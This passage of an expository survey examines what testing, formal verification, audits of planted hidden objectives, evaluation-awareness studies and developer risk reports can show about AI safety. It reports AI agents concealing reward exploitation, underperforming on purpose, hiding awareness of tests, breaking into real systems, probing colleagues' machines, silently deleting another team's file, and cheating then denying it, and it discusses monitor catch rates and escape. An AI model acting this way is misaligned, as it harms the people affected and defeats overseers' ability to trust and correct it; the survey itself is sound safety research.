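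A developer's track record adds only limited assurance. If we start with no information and all n products so far have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of being unsafe.

Proofs can contribute more, because they support the claim that a system never fails in a particular way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call this evidence for the "probability of perfection". Suppose we are 90% sure that a proof applies to the real system, and that if it doesn't, the system fails once in 1,000 uses. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the proof doesn't apply falls from 10% to about five in a million. But if the system would fail only once in a million uses, the same tests reduce that probability only to 9.9%. Testing can therefore reveal an error in a proof's assumptions if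 the error causes frequent failures, but is much less useful if the failures are rare.

The value of a clean result also depends on which hypotheses it is meant to distinguish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how probable the result is under each of two hypotheses. If a system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 200, 520 clean tests reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same tests reduce it only to 43%.

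Using more informative tests helps more than adding routine ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by this team would be as strong evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But the tester has to know both of the team's success rates, because if the team succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, a failed attack would not help tell them apart.

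### "Good enough" and "better" cost less than "optimal"

A developer may care about average performance as well as rare failures. *Policy testing* means checking whether a given policy's value exceeds a threshold. Suppose the household assistant follows the majority of looks for ten evenings with each of 100 independently drawn simulated owners, and averages 8.7 points out of 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the policy's true average is above 7.4. That is enough to show that it beats a policy of alternating between tidying and leaving the desk alone, which scores 5. This test doesn't require knowing the value of the best policy, which can be PSPACE-hard even to estimate.

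Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how many samples this kind of test needs when the tester knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The tester has a simulator that can try any action in any state. For a small allowed error probability δ, the expected number of samples is at least about T log(1/δ), where

1/T = inf_q Σ ω(s, a) KL(p(·|s, a) ‖ q(·|s, a)).

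Here p is the true set of transition probabilities, ω(s, a) is the share of samples taken of action a in state s, and q ranges over all transition probabilities that would reverse the answer. The test needs many samples if some q would produce almost the same observations as p.

Finding the closest such q is difficult because two sets of transition probabilities can both put the policy above the threshold while their average puts it below. Ariu and colleagues instead fix a distance from the estimated probabilities and search within that distance for the value most favourable to the opposite answer. They prove that their algorithm matches the lower bound as δ tends to zero. In their experiments, it also needed fewer samples than a method adapted from one for finding the best policy.

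Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, compare three goals for someone deciding which groups of people should receive a treatment:

- finding the optimal policy, which makes the best choice for every group;
- finding an *improving* policy, which does better than treating everyone and better than treating no one;
- deciding whether an improving policy exists.

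An algorithm that achieves one of these goals can also achieve those below it with the same data. The first goal can require infinitely many samples even when the second requires only finitely many. If the treatment has no effect on one group, either choice is optimal for that group, but no finite sample can distinguish a zero effect from a tiny benefit or harm. An improving policy can leave that group at the default and focus on groups with clear effects.

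Suppose there are ten groups, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the allowed error is 5%. If the treatment helps one group and harms another, each by at least 0.5, the guarantee for finding an improving policy requires 192 measurements of each option in each group. If the smallest effect in any group is 0.05, the guarantee for finding the optimal policy requires about 19,200.

It is harder to prove that researchers can know an improving policy exists without being able to find it. Suppose they know that a treatment harms one group, and they measure its effect once in each of a million other groups. If the treatment helps none of them, noise should make at most about 500,000 effects look positive, give or take 1,000. A count of 503,400 would be strong evidence that the treatment helps some groups. But most of the positive results would still be noise, so the researchers wouldn't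 know which groups to treat.

Bastani and colleagues prove a gap of this kind in certain cases with many groups. One measurement per group and option is enough to establish that an improving policy exists, but the number needed to find one grows with the number of groups, k. The result covers only *monotone* algorithms, which never treat one group while leaving out another whose evidence of benefit is at least as strong. The proved growth is slower than k^(1/16), which is about 2.4 for a million groups, ignoring constant factors.

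### Tests that repeat one another or differ from real use

All of these calculations can fail if the tests are not independent. Many safety tests are variations on a few templates, so passing one makes passing the next more likely. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, 10,000 tests are worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.0003 to about 0.001. This is only an approximation, but ignoring the correlation would make the bound look too strong. Similarly, an attacker who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial of an attack strategy, not 100.

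The test inputs also have to resemble those in real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that never appears in the tests, the system could fail on all of them, and no number of passed tests would rule out a 1% failure rate. Kaur found that prompts from two widely used safety benchmarks were much more similar to one another than to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks can still be useful, since their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, but developers can't apply their failure rates directly to ordinary use.

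Tests can still bound the failure rate in use when the difference between testing and use is known. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, so 10,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.003. Li and colleagues extend their bound on new kinds of failure to such cases by giving more weight to inputs that the tests underrepresent. But they point out that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one use to the next, past results give no information about the next use. Attackers can change their methods after a model's release, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

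### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Some methods get more information from each test than whether it passed or failed. For a given prompt, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a version of the model that produces harmful responses more often. It samples from this version and weights each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The rule of three would require about 30,000 samples without a harmful response to show that the probability was below that level. The method depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of harmful response as the original.

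Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast risks from prompts that nobody has tested. For each test prompt, they measure its *elicitation probability*, p, which is the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

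Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could predict a noticeable risk this way before seeing any harmful response.

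Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all the set sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make such forecasts more accurate.

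The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption can matter a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the risk of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, far short of billions of uses.

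The forecast also depends on the line continuing beyond the data. That is plausible when slightly worse prompts produce slightly higher risks. But a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular secret phrase. Ordinary prompts could then all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the forecast would miss the danger because there would be no upward trend to extend. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave a similar reason for distrusting extrapolation in software, where failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than a gradual increase in stress.

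## Experiments with approximate solvers, verifiers and audits

Worst-case theorems don't determine how hard a particular problem is, so researchers have to try solving it to find out. They have built an assistant for a game far too large to solve exactly, proved properties of networks with millions of parameters, and searched language models for flaws that other researchers had planted.

### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

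In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set an assistance game in the block-building computer game Minecraft. The person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The players share a reward of 1 point for each block they correctly place or remove, and lose 1 point for each mistake. There are about 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

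Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely house plans would take about 1,329 yes-or-no answers. But houses share many features, and an assistant that watches someone outline a foundation can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

The researchers fixed a model of how the person behaves, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. When they trained the assistant with PPO, the standard training algorithm, it learned to do almost nothing. Most early guesses about where to put a block are wrong and lose points. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, so the assistant gets a very noisy signal about its own actions.

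Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to. In an assistance game that depends on the unseen plan and on the person's next action, so AssistanceZero predicts both:

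1. From the history so far, the network estimates how likely each type of block is in each cell of the plan and what the person will do next. It also estimates the value of the situation and suggests promising actions.
2. The search simulates sequences of actions, using the predictions to fill in the person's moves and the rewards.
3. The assistant acts on the result of the search.
4. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network towards the true plans, the person's actual moves, the rewards earned and the actions that the search preferred.

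Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training. They used two simulated people, one that imitates recorded players, and another that also searches for good moves and builds about as fast as real people.

| Simulated person | Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates players | None | – | 200 |
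| Imitates players | Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 |
| Imitates players | AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |
| Imitates and searches | None | – | 245 |
| Imitates and searches | Pretrained to predict a builder's actions | 2% | 240 |
| Imitates and searches | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 3% | 241 |
| Imitates and searches | AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Switching off the search after training made no difference to the score, so the network had absorbed what the search taught it.

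The two pretrained assistants stand in for code-completion tools and for the first stage of training a chatbot. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second assistant, which was fine-tuned on only nine recorded sessions with an expert assistant. The researchers left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback because people find it hard to judge a single step to the left or a single block in isolation.

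Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

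Nobody can compute the best possible score in this game, so the study measures improvement over other assistants rather than distance from the optimum. The expert's higher rating shows there is room to improve, but not how much. The PSPACE-hardness of helping someone with a hidden goal is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with these results.

The game also makes its designers' job unusually easy, because the person knows exactly what they want and a computer can score every block against the plan. A convenient change to the reward can easily alter the target. In one variant of PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks to reduce noise, and they warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the person from building.

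### Proving properties of neural networks

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets for the year before. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores if it proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

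The most successful tools calculate bounds on what a network can output and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so the tool can bound the total only by 2, which is too loose to prove the property. If the tool treats positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each case, so the total is at most 1 and the property holds. The number of cases can double with every split.

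The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182.

| Network | Property | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The advice follows safety rules | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | The formula has no solution | 100 to 35,000 | About 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
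| Sentence classifier | Rewordings keep the right label | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | Changes to between one pixel and all of them keep the label | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers | Small changes to an image keep the label | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | Small changes to an image keep the label | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

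The first two rows compare most directly with the theorems. The collision-avoidance networks have far too many patterns of active units to check one by one, yet three tools settled every instance. When researchers first verified these networks, some instances took days and others never finished. The 3-SAT networks use much the same construction as the proof that verification is NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which had formulas of up to 100 variables. But the formulas were random, so they may not be among the hard cases.

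Other problems remain difficult. While preparing one set of instances, the organisers ran the winning tool for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be robust. It ran out of time on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% of those for the hardest network. Architecture can matter more than size, as the transformers in the last row of the table show. They have only two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification easier.

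Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but some of these proofs may be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. The designers had removed most transformer instances with a known violation, so false proofs would rarely be detected there. On other problems, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. They also marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

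Rounding makes the distinction even less clear. On a set of 50 cruise-control problems, the winner reported 34 proofs and another tool reported 17 violations, so at least one problem received both answers. Neither tool lost points, because the rules accept a violation that falls short by up to 0.0001 but don't count it as evidence against a proof. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks would matter more as AI writes the tools. Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 instances solved and no answers marked as incorrect.

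Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model that features in the audits below, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and about 900,000 times as many as the larger of the small vision transformers. Most of the proofs also cover only a small region around one input, such as every slightly altered version of one photograph. The property to be proved must also be stated mathematically, much as Brown and colleagues' tests for robots needed a list of the features that matter.

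The sentence classifier comes closest to language models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools check every point in a box that contains the rewordings of one sentence. They proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662. A violation may not correspond to a real sentence, because most points in the box may not represent one. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies the numbers.

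### Auditing a model with a hidden flaw

People can still investigate a property that nobody can state precisely enough to prove. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model they had trained to exploit its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They contrast this with a later game by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

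A game with people can't be repeated once the players know the answer, and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to examine. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. The investigator writes up to 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right.

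With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, another model writes many document openings, the suspect model continues them, and the investigator receives the results. Tools that read or alter the suspect model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall than the best text-only tools.

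How the flaw got into the model mattered as much as the tool. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training, and in 22% of runs on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For the latter group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

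Investigators often had useful evidence but failed to reach the right answer. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is hard, even though checking one is easy. Similarly, in the verification theorems, a violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it.

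At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden flaw, and the auditor never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the auditor finds 58% of flaws, finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw to 30%. If the auditor finds 22%, the probability falls only to 44%.

Repeating the same audit would help less than these averages suggest, because it tends to miss the same flaws each time. Using only conversation, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool, it found the first flaw in 37 runs and the second in 41. A developer would therefore do better to combine different audits than to repeat the best one.

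The benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model, because all 56 models have a planted flaw and the investigator knows this. Real auditors don't know whether a model has a flaw, and they have to decide when to stop looking.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

All of these success rates are for finding flaws that researchers planted deliberately, and natural flaws could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give one reason to expect them to be harder. Training a model on a narrow task changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerges over the whole of training may be spread more thinly. The list of 14 behaviours is also limited to flaws that somebody thought of.

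Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers give a particular flaw to study it. They took 80 small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained each from the same starting point with a gentler method. The original training had damaged the models' ability to converse and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from an ordinary model's. The more of its general ability a model regained through the new method, the more its hidden rule tended to show up under the logit lens, a common tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words.

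The same researchers found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations in small models, so they don't establish that the damage hid the flaws. Still, a failed audit of a model organism may reflect clumsy training more than a weak tool.

Training models not to confess also makes their flaws differ from natural ones. A natural flaw, such as a tendency to flatter, may be easy to see because nothing has taught the model to hide it. A capable model hiding a goal of its own might conceal it better than any of the 56 models do. An audit benchmark can therefore rank tools and identify those that fail even on easy cases. Using its success rates to estimate the chance of finding a natural flaw would require a collection of natural flaws discovered by other means.

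### Models that know how tests work

Audits and safety tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way during testing as it does elsewhere. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption by fine-tuning models on texts describing evaluation procedures. Großmann reports that these models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that awareness of testing can inflate measured safety.

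The design shows that knowledge about tests can raise a safety score. It doesn't measure how much of an existing model's score comes from such knowledge, which the model could have learned from research papers in its training data. A higher refusal rate is inflated only if the model refuses less often in ordinary use than on the benchmark. If the model became more cautious everywhere, the higher rate would reflect a real change in its behavior.

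Other experiments directly change a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a change that made Llama 3.1 8B worse at telling tests from ordinary use. On 200 harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose by 7.5 percentage points, while a random change of the same size had no such effect. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between models, although the change may have affected more than awareness.

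The effect doesn't always appear, and it doesn't always make a model behave more safely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites one study in which the effect's size and direction varied between models, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. What the model thinks the test is for may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with risky requests to a model's belief that its capabilities are being tested, so a model that mistook a safety test for a capability test could look less safe than it is.

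To correct for a model's awareness of being tested, evaluators would need to know when it is aware. They usually look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but a model can stop making such remarks and still be aware. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought up testing unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11% for Opus 4.5.

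Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal information missing from its reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then applied three families of tools to its internal activity before the symbol appeared, but none could reliably predict whether it would appear.

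This was meant to be an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model had said it suspected a test on 14% of the HarmBench prompts. The planted awareness therefore differs from the natural kind on the type of test where it matters most, and a tool that misses one might still detect the other.

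## What developers and evaluators claim about deployed models

Developers deploy models that nobody has proved safe and publish documents explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators review some of these documents and run their own tests. Developers and evaluators could make five kinds of claims, ranging from strongest to weakest in what they imply about the model itself.

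| Claim | Example for the household assistant | What someone needs to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for a stated target | No policy with the same signals earns more | The target and the best achievable value |
| Within ε of the optimum | No policy earns over half a point more | The target and an upper limit on the best value |
| No failure found in n tests | It threw away no letters in 10,000 tests | A way to recognise failures, and tests that resemble real use |
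| Better than another system | It throws away fewer letters than last year's model | The same tests for both systems |
| Low risk for some other reason | Its arm can't reach the letters | Evidence that the limit really holds |

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models as low. The assessment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk very low, though not fully negligible, and Anthropic still rated it very low in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its rating because of recent incidents in which its models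 carried out cyberattacks during tests.

Anthropic considers eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code or copying itself to outside computers. In simplified form, it estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment as

P(it exists) × (harm if nobody intervenes) × P(safeguards fail).

Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so for that misalignment the first factor is high and the argument relies on the other two. For severe misalignment that would appear in most situations, the argument relies mainly on the first factor, which Anthropic considers very low. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic argues that its expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably stop it.

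Much of this depends on the claim that the models probably can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If they can, finding no severe misalignment is weak evidence that there is none, as with the audits for planted flaws.

Anthropic gives four reasons to think that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It considers the four together stronger than any one alone. But they are not independent, because finding no misalignment in earlier models or in the assessment is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed it.

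The argument about safeguards is stronger for harms that take many attempts. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability 20%, independently of the others, it catches at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. It would miss a single irreversible action 80% of the time. Anthropic therefore argues separately that its safeguards would probably stop irreversible harms, such as a model escaping its control. It acknowledges that its models may be better at hiding, or more aware of tests, than it believes.

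### METR's agreement and its reasons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

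A claim that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited can be true even if the model is misaligned. Suppose a model would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were misaligned and every safeguard failed. The developer can then claim that the risk is at most 0.1% without showing that the model is aligned. If a more capable successor would have a 10% chance under the same conditions, alignment and safeguards would together have to reduce the risk a hundredfold to keep it at 0.1%. The developer would then need evidence about alignment that it didn't need for the earlier model.

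In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra lacks the skill to break into such systems, though this doesn't show that it would cause a catastrophe.

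Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR also separated the conclusion from the argument for it in two reviews of another risk, that AI systems will take over research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but later tests and the lack of public reports of such automation persuaded it. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR again accepted that the risk had been low in its *Review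 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a "no failure found" claim. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

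The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The 481 million transcripts don't support the bound of about one failure in 160 million that the rule of three would give for that many tests without a failure. Most of the transcripts weren't tests of whether a model would break into a real system, and the search could have missed incidents. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence of how good the search was, but a search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

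### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage from training to public release. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around them. OpenAI reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

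OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other industries use for systems whose failure could kill people. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. New kinds of complexity can appear whenever models become more capable, so evidence about earlier models may not apply to newer ones.

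The claim here is that layers of safeguards keep the risk manageable, which could be true even if a model sometimes pursues the wrong aims. Tests of the safeguards are more informative than descriptions of them, because tests can show how often they work. OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks on which a model had previously misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The new system caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old one, and reviewers judged the ones it missed to be low in severity.

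This supports the claim that the monitoring is better than before. But the set contained only misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how much both systems miss. The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. In one of the missed cases, the model explored its owner's other machines without a good reason and tried to enter other employees' machines. Those attempts failed, so the low rating may partly reflect the access controls.

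### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which supports comparisons between models. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

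The table below combines rates from Gray Swan's page with four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
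| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences may depend on a few scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models. The average would be badly misleading for a user whose work resembles that scenario.

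The number of scenarios also limits what a low score shows about other tasks. Even if a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, it could cheat in up to 11% of the scenarios the testers might have chosen, at 95% confidence. The real scenarios share environments, so they are probably less informative than 25 independent ones. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

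Other tests have found much more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, often by looking up published solutions. An earlier audit found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts on such tasks. The strictest warning reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it for four models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks and instructions used in the test.

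Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that minor cheating predicts worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions some support for this from an Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model that rarely cheats on small tasks could still fail on an important one, and Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't measure that.

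### Does any developer claim strong alignment?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims in these documents that a model is optimal for a stated target or within ε of the optimum. Both describe behaviour that counts against such a claim. After the break-ins, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also blamed poor operational security.

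People can describe the same incidents very differently if they haven't agreed on an alignment target beforehand. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that letter. Großmann argues that we should judge alignment against a target chosen in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. Harm alone doesn't show whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none.

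OpenAI and METR now use definitions of misalignment that include unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, even if it causes no harm. Under these definitions, one unauthorised break-in by a model would disprove the claim that it is always aligned, but not the claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.

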